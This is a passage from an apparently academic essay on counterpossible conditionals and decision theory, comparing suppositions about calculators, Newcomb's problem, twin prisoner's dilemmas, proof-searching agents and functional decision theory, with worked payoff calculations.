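In both cases, a *selection function* picks out the worlds that matter for a given supposition. The axioms allow it to pick worlds in which the third calculator shows 669168 or worlds in which the calculator shows 669186. In a stronger version of the logic, the function must pick at least one world. This stops counterpossibles from being trivially true, but it doesn't determine which world the function picks.

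Demanding more from a logic would be unfair. Lewis's logic doesn't determine whether a particular match would have lit if struck, but in that case we can add chemistry and the match's recent history. For the third calculator, the relevant facts are (a), (b) and (c), and we already know all of them.

### A supposition that mathematicians have made precise

Some counterpossibles are definitely true or false, and the clearest examples come from computability. A problem is *decidable* if some program correctly answers yes or no in every case. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program eventually halts, which sentences of first-order logic are valid (true under every interpretation), or which sentences of arithmetic are true. *Counterpossibles in Science* (Jenny 2018) compares two conditionals. It is true that if the validity problem were decidable, the halting problem would be too, but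 it is false that if the validity problem were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too.

In *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Jenny traces this way of talking to a 1958 book by the logician Martin Davis, who asks what else we could solve if we could solve a given problem. Jenny argues that computability theorists rely on such conditionals and distinguish true ones from false ones, which would make no sense if all of them were true. (*The counterpossibles of science* examines this argument critically, together with similar arguments about other sciences.)

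The two conditionals have definite truth values because mathematicians have agreed on what to hold fixed. They imagine a program that carries out ordinary steps but can also consult an *oracle*, a source that correctly answers any question about validity. They can prove that some program with this oracle decides the halting problem, and that no such program decides arithmetical truth.

We could treat the false product the same way by imagining an oracle that gives 669168 for 678 × 987. A calculator that consults the oracle will show 669168, while the third calculator, which doesn't consult it, will show 669186. This answer is definite, but we got it by supposing something possible, namely that some devices rely on a faulty source. Fiona could ask which predictors would be wrong if they relied on a false report of her decision, but she would learn nothing about a predictor who worked out the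 decision independently.

### Giving 13 extra factors

Baron and colleagues have a different reason for changing mathematical facts. They want to extend the counterfactual theory of explanation, on which a cause explains an effect if the effect would have been different without it. Some scientific explanations seem to depend on mathematics as well as causes. For example, certain North American cicadas emerge every 13 or 17 years. One explanation is that these numbers are prime, so the cicadas rarely emerge at the same time as predators with shorter cycles. Baron and colleagues want it to be true that if 13 had also had the factors 2 and 6, these cicadas would not have 13-year life cycles.

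Their method is to choose what to hold fixed, change the fact in the antecedent, and trace the consequences through everything else. To make 2 and 6 factors of 13, they replace multiplication with *multiplication\**, a function that gives 13 for 2 and 6 and otherwise matches multiplication. They also hold fixed the correspondence between numbers and lengths of time, so a 13-year interval divides into spans of two or six years. The cicadas would then meet predators with two-year and six-year cycles, and a 13-year cycle would no longer be the best defence.

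They use an analogy to answer the argument that all numbers would be equal. Suppose John wore a green jacket for a photograph, and we ask what would have happened if he had worn a blue one. It would be silly to insist that his jacket was still green and conclude that green is blue. They think someone who supposes that 5 + 7 is 13 and still uses the fact that it is 12 makes the same mistake.

They admit that it is easier to see what else would change in the jacket example. If John had worn the blue jacket, the green one would have been somewhere else. It is less clear whether subtraction would stop working or some other rule would fail if 5 + 7 were 13. They reply that every counterfactual requires decisions about what to hold fixed, and that mathematical ones may require more.

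Baron and colleagues' rule is to hold fixed as much of mathematics as possible without causing a contradiction. For the third calculator, we can keep any two of (a), (b) and (c), but not all three, so three different choices satisfy the rule. They foresee such cases and say that we should choose whichever set interests us, depending on the context.

This flexibility does little harm in the study of explanation, where the context usually makes clear what we want to explain. It does more harm in Newcomb's problem, because Fiona would get $1,000 on one choice and $1,001,000 on another. She can't use her interests to choose between them, because she would then pick whichever one was worth more.

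The correspondence between numbers and the world raises the same difficulty. Numbers describe many physical systems, and if all of these systems had to change with arithmetic, the law of gravity might be so different that galaxies never formed and there were no cicadas. Baron and colleagues therefore hold fixed only the correspondence between numbers and the cicadas' life cycles, and allow the others to fail. For the calculators, we would have to decide whether the third display must change with the product, which was the original question.

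They also don't claim to have shown that their conditionals are true. They assume that the explanation of the cicadas works and ask what we must hold fixed for the conditional about 13 to be true. To use the method this way, Fiona would already have to know whether the prediction would change.

### Two, two and three

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Counter Countermathematical Explanations*, argues that even the change to 13 is less contained than it looks. Writing ×* for multiplication*, she derives a contradiction from a few small products:

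```
2 ×* 6 = 13   and   6 = 2 ×* 3,   so   2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 13
3 ×* 4 = 12   and   4 = 2 ×* 2,   so   2 ×* 2 ×* 3 = 12
```

This also violates the theorem that every whole number above 1 has its own set of prime factors, because 12 and 13 would both have the factors 2, 2 and 3. Kasirzadeh considers ways to avoid the contradiction, such as removing 12 from the numbers or refusing to substitute equals for equals, and concludes that they all damage arithmetic far beyond the number 13.

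Kasirzadeh's derivation leaves out the brackets. With them, the first line gives 2 ×* (2 ×* 3) and the second gives 3 ×* (2 ×* 2), which must be equal only if the order and grouping of the factors make no difference. A function that breaks that rule for a few numbers is consistent. So Baron and colleagues are right that a suitable function exists, but, as Kasirzadeh argues, it preserves much less of ordinary arithmetic than they suggest.

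Baron and colleagues could reply that the lost rule doesn't matter in the cicada example. They say we need to remove only the contradictions that bear on the conditional we are evaluating. When we suppose that Suzy did not throw a rock at a bottle, we don't usually ask what happened in her brain to stop her. This is a fair defence of the cicada example, where it is enough that 13-year intervals divide in new ways. It doesn't work for the third calculator, because (c) is the rule that connects its method to the product, and we can't work out what the calculator would display without deciding whether that rule still holds.

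Another option is a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Kasirzadeh objects that a logic that allows some contradictions need not allow this one, and that its defenders should explain why this one is harmless. A decision maker would also have a practical problem, because even if 678 × 987 could be both 669186 and 669168, a display shows only one number and a box contains only one sum of money.

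### Surgery on a graph with a node for the algorithm

Soares and Fallenstein looked for a formal procedure that an idealized agent could follow. Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic programs. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Their first attempt is essentially the surgery that Fiona performs on D. The agent's algorithm, A(), has its own node, with arrows to both players' moves. Setting the node to "cooperate" gives a payoff of 2 and setting it to "defect" gives 1, so the agent cooperates.

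To build the graph, the agent must recognise its own algorithm even in an opponent that is written in another programming language or deliberately disguised. Even a perfect detector of copies would not be enough, because it would miss an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph for this opponent needs an extra node for the random factor. With that node, the agent can calculate that cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4.

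The agent must also know how a change to one algorithm's node affects the nodes of others. If the opponent's program refers to the agent's, the effect is clear. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens to algorithms that are correlated with the agent's without referring to it. The third calculator runs an algorithm of this kind, and we can draw its place in the graph in two ways:

```
graph 1:    678 × 987  →  third display

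graph 2:    677 × 987  →  678 × 987
            677 × 987  →  third display
```

Both graphs give the correct number for every display when nobody intervenes. If we set 678 × 987 to 669168, the third display changes in graph 1 and stays the same in graph 2. No experiment can show which graph is right, so the agent has to know that before it can draw the arrows.

### Searching for proofs

In their other attempt, Soares and Fallenstein do without a graph. They represent the whole environment as a program, E(), which contains the agent and computes the outcome. The agent then looks for proofs from the standard axioms of arithmetic, in the following order:

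```
for each outcome o, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
        if the axioms prove "if A() = a, then E() = o":  choose a
if there is no such proof:  choose the first action on the list
```

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to the outcome 3. It finds none for cooperating, and none for defecting, because its opponent would defect too. It then finds a proof that cooperating leads to the outcome 2, so it cooperates. The agent never has to look for its copy in the environment. If the opponent's program is equivalent to its own, a proof can use that fact even if the two programs look very different.

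This seems to be what the third calculator needs. A proof can use (c) to show that if 678 × 987 is 669168, then the third display shows 669168. But the axioms also prove (a) and (b), so they prove that under the same supposition the display shows 669186. They also prove that it shows any other number, because they prove that the supposition is false, and a false supposition implies anything.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent for which this proof search gives the wrong answer. The actions High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and the program A() always chooses Low. We use the search to find out what the best choice would have been. It begins with the outcome 3 and happens to try Medium before High. The axioms prove that A() is Low and therefore not Medium, so they also prove "if A() = Medium, then E() = 3". The search stops there and returns Medium, which is worth only 2.

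The procedure is safer when it evaluates itself, that is, when A() is the program doing the search. Soares and Fallenstein credit the argument to Tsvi Benson-Tilsen:

1. Suppose that the axioms prove that the agent will not take some action a.
2. Then they also prove that if it takes a, it gets the best outcome on the list.
3. The search starts with the best outcome, so it will stop there, either at a or at another action with a similar proof.
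4. If it stopped at a, the agent would take a, and the axioms would have proved something false.
5. So it stops at another action, b, and takes it. Since the axioms prove that b leads to the best outcome, the agent gets the best outcome.

So either the agent gets the best outcome, or there is no action that the axioms can prove the agent won't take. In the second case, none of the proofs the agent finds depends on a supposition that the axioms can refute.

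This protects the agent only because the axioms can't prove enough about what it will do. Like the material conditionals in Taylor's counterfactual nonrealism, the proofs can't guide anyone who already knows what the program chooses.

The procedure also needs a way to tell whether a proof exists, which no ordinary computer can always do, though Soares and Fallenstein accept this in a definition of the best choice. More seriously, it looks for a guaranteed outcome, and a predictor who is right 99% of the time doesn't provide one. Using an average instead would again require conditional probabilities that are undefined for an action the agent certainly won't take.

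Giving every action a small probability isn't enough to solve this, as Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit its hardware. If it takes the best action, its hardware is probably damaged, and it would pay a large sum to have itself reset. The probabilities are now defined, but they describe what would make the agent take the action instead of what the action would achieve.

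### Supposing an output without the reasons for it

The cosmic rays illustrate a general problem with an agent's suppositions about itself. If Fiona watched an exact copy of herself choose action A2 over A1, she could infer that A2 had the higher expected utility, along with any facts about the world that would make it higher. Yudkowsky points out that she must not infer this when she only *supposes* that her own procedure outputs A2. The agent who deduced that an action worth 6 must be worth at least 7 made this mistake. But Fiona should still conclude that her copies would output A2, because otherwise she would be reasoning like Carl.

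He has suggested two remedies. Fiona could separate physical deductions from logical ones, so that within the supposition she may deduce that other machines output A2 but not that A2 is better than A1. Or she could arrange logical facts in an order like causal order. "A2 is better than A1" would then come before "the output is A2", and surgery on the output would not change the comparison.

Drescher (2010), in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, tests these ideas on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. An infallible predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if exactly one of two statements is true:

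```
D:  Fiona would take only box B if she saw that it was full
E:  a certain very distant digit of pi is zero
```

Fiona can't calculate the digit, so she gives E a probability of 0.1. She looks at the boxes and sees that B is full, which means exactly one of the statements is true.

Suppose she now reasons that if she took both boxes, D would be false, so E would have to be true. In that case the digit would be zero, box B would still be full and she would get $1,001,000. That is better than $1,000,000, so she takes both. But an agent who reasons like this makes D false, and then box B is full only if the digit really is zero. If she settles for the $1,000 in box A whenever B is empty, her prospects before she sees the boxes are:

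```
one box when B is full:      0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000   =  $900,100
two boxes when B is full:    0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000   =  $101,000
```

Yudkowsky told Drescher that one computation depends on another if supposing different outputs for the second lets us infer new facts about the first. By that definition, a digit of pi depends on how many boxes Fiona takes. Yudkowsky agrees in his reply that this is wrong. Intuitively, her decision controls whether the box is full, while the digit stays the same. But he concedes that this intuition is hard to justify, because the output of her decision function is just as constant as the digit, and changing either makes the model equally inconsistent.

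At the time, he preferred a solution that used a form of the separation between physical and logical deduction. Fiona learned by looking at a box, not by proof, that exactly one of D and E is true, so she should draw the box as an effect of both statements. Then, when she changes D, the state of the box changes but pi does not.

Drescher doubts that we can separate the two kinds of knowledge in this way. If a computer proves a theorem and Fiona reads the result on its screen, she has observed a physical object, but we would normally say that she has learned mathematics. The predictor could also simulate the universe, prove that its laws and starting conditions lead to a full box, and tell Fiona about the proof. She would then know through mathematics that the box is full, which she previously knew by looking.

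Yudkowsky refined the rule in response, so that one computation controls another only if we can know that they are correlated without anybody having already computed the result. For example, suppose a reliable informant tells Fiona that she and a player called X will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. If X is a piece of paper with "defect" written on it, and the informant only compared the two moves, Fiona has no control over X and should defect. If the informant had instead analysed two programs and proved that they must agree, without finding out what either would do, her decision could control the other move. Yudkowsky admits that the rule looks somewhat ad hoc.

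This rule gives the answer 669168 for the third calculator, because we know from (c), without doing either multiplication, that its display must match the product. But the rule doesn't settle what happens inside the machine. Before the last addition, a register holds the result of 677 × 987. We also know without multiplying that this result must be 987 less than the product, so by the same rule the register should hold 668181. But the machine is in working order and multiplies 677 by 987 in the usual way, which gives 668199.

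### Putting mathematical facts in order

Yudkowsky's other remedy would avoid this conflict if we could say which mathematical facts come before which others. Drescher asks what an arrow from one such fact to another would mean, and what would prevent the arrows from forming a cycle. He adds that if we had a reliable way to find these arrows, we could use it directly to make decisions.

Kasirzadeh says that Baron and colleagues made a similar proposal in a later paper. They hold fixed the "upstream" facts, on which the changed fact depends, and let the "downstream" facts vary. She replies that her contradiction about 12 and 13 starts from products of 2, 3 and 4, which come earlier in the sequence of numbers, so the proposal still doesn't tell us how to avoid the contradiction.

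Definitions could put mathematical facts in order. The usual axioms of arithmetic define multiplication one step at a time, so that 678 × 987 is 678 × 986 plus 678, and 678 × 986 is 678 × 985 plus 678. Every step before 678 × 987 would be upstream of it, and so would all of addition, which the axioms define before multiplication. We could then change the product without changing the earlier facts.

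This order gives a definite answer for the third calculator. The product 677 × 987 belongs to a separate chain, and addition hasn't changed, so the display shows 669186. But the calculator in Mongolia does long multiplication. Its partial products, 678 × 7, 678 × 80 and 678 × 900, all come before 678 × 987 in the chain, so they keep their values. Their sum is still 669186, so the Mongolian display would stay the same even though the product would have changed.

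The same thing happens with a predictor who simulates Fiona. The simulation calculates the value of each option, compares them and reports the better one. If Fiona supposes a different output but leaves the comparison alone, as Yudkowsky's remedy requires, a simulation that follows the same steps still calculates that one box is better and predicts "one box". To change the prediction, she must draw an arrow directly from her function's output to the predictor's report, bypassing the steps that produce it. A real simulation that calculated that one box was better and then reported "two boxes" would be malfunctioning, like a calculator with a rewired display.

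## Cases in which the suppositions recommend different actions

In most decisions, these suppositions all recommend the same action. If someone offers Fiona either $1 or $100, she can suppose that this run of her program gives a different output, that every run does, that her brain is running a different program, or that her decision function has a different value. In each case, taking the $100 leaves her $99 better off than taking the $1. The four suppositions can recommend different actions only when something besides her own act, such as a predictor's forecast or a copy's choice, depends on her program or its output.

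### A predictor who proves the answer

Consider a predictor in Newcomb's problem who reads the code of Fiona's program but never runs it. She proves from the axioms of arithmetic what the program outputs for the input Fiona will have, and puts $1,000,000 in box B if that output is "one box". She makes no mistakes, and box A holds its usual $1,000.

The program runs only once, when Fiona chooses, so overwriting every run means overwriting that one. Overwriting its output doesn't change what is in box B, so taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking one, whichever program she has. The overwrite also doesn't show that the proof is mistaken, because the proof is about what the program outputs when nobody interferes.

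If Fiona instead supposes that her function has a different value, she expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both. As with the third calculator, this relies on assuming an arrow, here from the function's output to the predictor's conclusion. If she kept every earlier line of the proof, the prediction would stay the same. Supposing a different program gives the same figures without that assumption, as long as the change comes before the predictor reads the code.

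A defender of joint interventions could have the technicians alter the predictor's notebook as well. But the notebook is not a run of the program, so the only reason to include it is a prior belief that the prediction should change with the output. Fiona's arrow already represents that belief.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) comes close to this case. The players are programs that read each other's source code, and the paper analyses them with provability logic, a formal system for reasoning about which statements have proofs. It describes the game as analogous to Newcomb's problem. The results depend on what the programs mean in that logic rather than on how their code is written, so two programs with quite different code can cooperate.

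Suppose Fiona's program plays an opponent that cooperates if it can prove that she will, and otherwise defects. The payoffs are those of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Overwriting her output with "defect" raises her payoff from $1,000,000 to $1,001,000, because the opponent's proof was about her program, so the opponent still cooperates. If her function had the value "defect", she would expect the opponent to find no proof and defect, leaving her with $1,000. Overwriting every run of her program wouldn't change the opponent's action either, because the opponent runs a different program.

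### Blackmail with stolen source code

Soares and Fallenstein describe a case with much higher stakes. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the system pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only after becoming confident that the system will pay. Before the researcher decides, the system can modify itself so that it will never give in.

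If the system supposes that only the program on its own machine changes, the researcher's copy of the code stays the same, and so does the prediction. The modification then looks harmful, because it would raise the loss from $100 million to $150 million if the virus came anyway. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a system following causal decision theory might pay $49 million to avoid being modified.

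However, the original code itself decides whether to accept the modification. If it outputs "accept", the researcher can work this out and won't release the virus. Supposing a different output of the original function therefore recommends accepting the modification, whereas supposing a late change to one machine's program recommends against it.

### A predictor who runs a simulation

Causal decision theory can give a different answer if the predictor has to simulate the participant. Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that nobody could predict people almost perfectly without simulating their thoughts in detail. He assumes that how something functions determines whether it is conscious, so the simulated person would be conscious too. Fiona then couldn't tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one.

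If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box puts $1,000,000 in the real Fiona's box. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half, so the advantage of one box is:

```
0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000  =  $499,500
```

A causal decision theorist who considers changing only the run she is in therefore takes one box. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) similarly argues that if you may be the simulation, your decision can affect the predictor through ordinary causation. Changing both runs together is worth $999,000, exactly twice as much as changing only her own, because it adds the contributions of both runs.

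The argument works only if the simulated Fiona cares how much money the real one gets. Neal thinks it would be bizarre for her not to care, since their thoughts are nearly identical and she is never sure that she isn't the real one.

If the predictor proves the answer without simulating Fiona, she knows that she is the real one, and causal decision theory again recommends taking two boxes. Neal would doubt that anyone could predict a human being this way. But his argument about simulation concerns human brains, and people can prove things about some programs without running them. He adds that AI participants on ordinary digital computers would be easy to duplicate, and he leaves open whether the right choice for them is the same as for humans.

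Neal also considers a predictor who runs three imperfect simulations and predicts the majority choice. Participants then do best by randomizing, taking one box with a probability of about 0.99983. If only one simulation takes two boxes, the prediction is still one box, and the real participant occasionally picks up the extra $1,000. The average gain over always taking one box is eight cents. An agent who supposes that all four runs, the three simulations and her own, must give the same output will miss this gain. To find it, she would have to suppose a different probability, common to all the runs, and let their outputs vary.

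### Twins that make mistakes

Copies can also differ by accident. Suppose Andy and his copy play the prisoner's dilemma on computers that each have an independent 1% chance of reversing the program's output just before it takes effect. In the closest published case, from Soares and Fallenstein, only the opponent deviates, doing the opposite of the agent 20% of the time.

Each player gets $1,000,000 if the other cooperates, plus $1,000 if he himself defects. If the function's value is "cooperate", the copy cooperates with probability 0.99 and Andy defects by accident with probability 0.01. The expected payoffs are:

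```
function's value is "cooperate":   0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000  =  $990,010
function's value is "defect":      0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000  =   $10,990
```

A joint intervention on the final outputs gives $1,000,000 for cooperating and $1,000 for defecting, because it overrides the faults as well as the program. Both suppositions favour cooperating, and they would do so at any fault rate below one half. If each computer errs with probability ε, supposing that the function's value is "cooperate" has an advantage of (1 − 2ε) × $999,000 over supposing that it is "defect". The faults need not be independent. If a single power surge reversed both outputs 1% of the time, the average payoffs would be the same, since they depend only on how often each player errs.

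The two sets of figures differ because of when the technicians intervene. If they set both results just *before* the faults can occur, the joint intervention also gives $990,010 and $10,990. Editing the program before anyone copies it gives the same figures. Andy can get the right figures from either change without supposing anything impossible.

Changing only Andy's final output favours defecting. If the shared program cooperates, he can expect $990,000 from cooperating and $991,000 from defecting. Neal describes two embezzlers who face the same payoffs and must each decide whether to divert a payment. He recommends defecting because neither can affect what the other does. His embezzlers are separate people who know little about how each other decides, but the same reasoning would apply to faulty copies unless one of them might be a simulation run for the other's benefit.

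Even when the two suppositions rank the actions the same way, they can assign different expected payoffs, and that difference can affect other choices. Suppose a speculator offers each twin $995,000 in advance for his winnings. A twin who imagines setting both final outputs values cooperation at $1,000,000 and refuses. A twin who imagines a different value of the function expects $990,010 and accepts. Accepting is better, because twins whose program cooperates win about $990,010 each on average. The twin who refuses overestimates his winnings because the overwrite he imagines also removes the faults, which can still occur in the actual computation.

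### Real overwrites and supposed ones

Suppose that the computers are reliable and Andy's program cooperates, but an outsider actually overwrites his output. The copy in the other room still cooperates, so Andy gets the extra $1,000.

Someone who saw only Andy's result might conclude that defecting leads to a better outcome. The randomized trials that MacDermott and colleagues propose can assign actions as well as decision rules, as long as the experimenters are outside the system, so that, for example, a predictor could not have foreseen the assignment.

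A trial of this kind on one twin in each pair would show that defecting earns $1,000 more, whichever program the twins share. This result is correct for a change to one run. But the trial leaves the other twin undisturbed by design, so it can't show what would happen if both runs gave a different output.

An observed overwrite can be a poor guide to the effects of a supposed change, even in the same run. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the cosmic-ray example, an agent chooses between $1 and $100, and must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up if she learns that a ray has reversed her choice.

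An agent who follows evidential decision theory and believes that she almost always takes the $1 expects to end up $900 poorer if she takes the $100, so she takes the $1. But all four of the suppositions here allow an agent to suppose a different choice without supposing a ray, and an agent who does so expects to gain $100.

A program can also overwrite its own result. Suppose the last instruction in Andy's program replaces "cooperate" with "defect" in the output register. The register in his room changes exactly as it did when the outsider changed it. But the copy has the same instruction, so both players defect and each gets $1,000.

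In this case, the function the program computes has the value "defect", and the replacement is one of the program's steps in computing that value, so nobody has intervened on the program. If the instruction instead replaced the result only when a lamp in the room was on, the lamp would be part of the input. With the lamp on in only one room, the twins would act differently while computing the same function.

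Soares and Fallenstein's discussion of programs that rewrite themselves depends on the same distinction. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If a program that follows causal decision theory can rewrite itself before anyone copies it, it will make itself cooperate. If it misses that chance and each copy can rewrite itself later, neither copy will, because each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. But the copies are running the same code on the same input, so if one rewrote itself, the other would too.

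Soares and Fallenstein agree, however, that a programmer who can change only one copy's code after the copying should make that copy defect. Her edit comes from outside the agent, so the other copy won't change with it.

Real and supposed changes can also occur in the same problem. As an illustration, suppose that both twins know that an outsider will toss a coin to select one of them and set that twin's output to "defect". They have the same information, so they still have the same input. If the function's value is "cooperate", Andy has an even chance of being the one who defects against a cooperator and an even chance of being the one who cooperates with a defector:

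```
function's value is "cooperate":   0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $0  =  $500,500
function's value is "defect":      both defect                  =    $1,000
```

Setting both programs' results before the outsider acts gives the same figures. Changing Andy's result alone matters only if the outsider selects the copy. In that case, Andy gets $1,000 if he defects and nothing if he cooperates, so defecting is $500 better on average. Nobody disputes what the outsider's overwrite does, but Carl and Fiona would choose differently.

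### Payoffs that depend on the program

In all these games, the program affects the result only through its output. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe a mind reader who gives $1,000,000 to anyone she predicts would take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, or to anyone who follows evidential decision theory. They accept that no decision theory does best in every such problem. They limit their claim for functional decision theory to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in that problem.

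An example with two boxes shows how such a payoff separates the suppositions. An agent can take either an amber box containing $1 or a blue box containing $100. A mind reader also pays $1,000,000 to anyone who runs a program that always picks the option whose name comes first in the alphabet. The boxes are an illustration, but the program is adapted from an example by Yudkowsky and Soares. The alphabetical program takes the amber box and collects $1,000,001, while Fiona's program takes the blue box and gets $100.

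If Fiona supposes a different output for this run, for every run or for her function, she still isn't running the alphabetical program, so the amber box is worth $1 to her and the blue box $100. An FDT′ agent instead asks how she would fare with each of several other programs, and then does what the best one would do. She finds that the alphabetical program does best, so she takes the amber box. But the mind reader sees that she is running FDT′ and pays her nothing, so she ends up with $1.

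Her comparison would be useful if she could install the alphabetical program before the mind reader examined her, but it is a poor guide to choosing a box with the program she already has. Fiona would also install the alphabetical program if she had the option, since installing it would then be one of her possible outputs.

Supposing only the smallest edit avoids this mistake, because a program that differs from Fiona's only in taking the amber box here isn't the alphabetical program. But this method fails when the reward is for her exact code. Suppose the mind reader pays $1,000,000 to anyone who runs Fiona's program character for character, and Fiona expects this program to take the amber box. Any edit that made it take the blue box would forfeit the reward. She calculates $1,000,001 for amber and $100 for blue, so she takes the amber box. Like the agent who fears cosmic rays, she avoids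 the better option because of what she thinks must accompany it.

If a technician overwrote her output with "blue", her code would stay intact and she would collect $1,000,100. So she can see that the blue box is worth $99 more by supposing a change to just one run, without supposing anything impossible.

A causal model can represent this kind of payoff if it has separate variables for how the agent decides and what she does. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, adds a variable for the decision theory that an agent follows and another for her model of the world. An arrow from the decision theory to the payoff that doesn't pass through the act can then represent the mind reader's reward. Setting the decision theory can change both the act and the reward, but setting the act doesn't change the reward.

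Sjölander evaluates decision theories by imagining an intervention that makes a whole population follow one of them, perhaps through education or policy. This can give a different answer from imagining a change to one person. Neal describes an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills everyone's box B if most potential participants would take one box, and otherwise leaves every box B empty. One person who switches to two boxes gains $1,000. If everyone had learned to take two boxes before the predictor surveyed the population, each would get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. A policymaker could care about that loss even if Neal is right that each participant should take both boxes.

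It can be hard to tell whether a payoff depends on the program or on the output. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who keeps a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who takes the same action as the copy. The rule is stated only in terms of actions, but Carl might escape and Fiona never can. If she supposes a change to her own run alone, she expects to escape by doing the opposite of what the copy does. If she supposes a change to every run or to the function, she correctly expects punishment whatever she does. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the game as unfair to her, but they have no principled general way to convert it into a game that is equally unfair to someone else.

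The table compares the suppositions in four of the illustrations. Each figure is the advantage of one box over two, of cooperating over defecting, or of the blue box over the amber one. A minus sign means that the other action is better. The row for another program assumes that the change comes before anyone reads or copies the code. In the last column, the other program is the alphabetical one. The row for the function's value assumes arrows from the function to the prediction and to both twins. The first two rows set final outputs for the faulty twins, and results before the outsider acts for the twins who expect a coin toss.

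```
                        predictor     faulty       coin-toss    reward for
what changes            who proves    twins        overwrite    a program
one run                   −$1,000      −$1,000        −$500         +$99
every run                 −$1,000    +$999,000    +$499,500         +$99
another program         +$999,000    +$979,020    +$499,500    −$999,901
the function's value    +$999,000    +$979,020    +$499,500         +$99
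```
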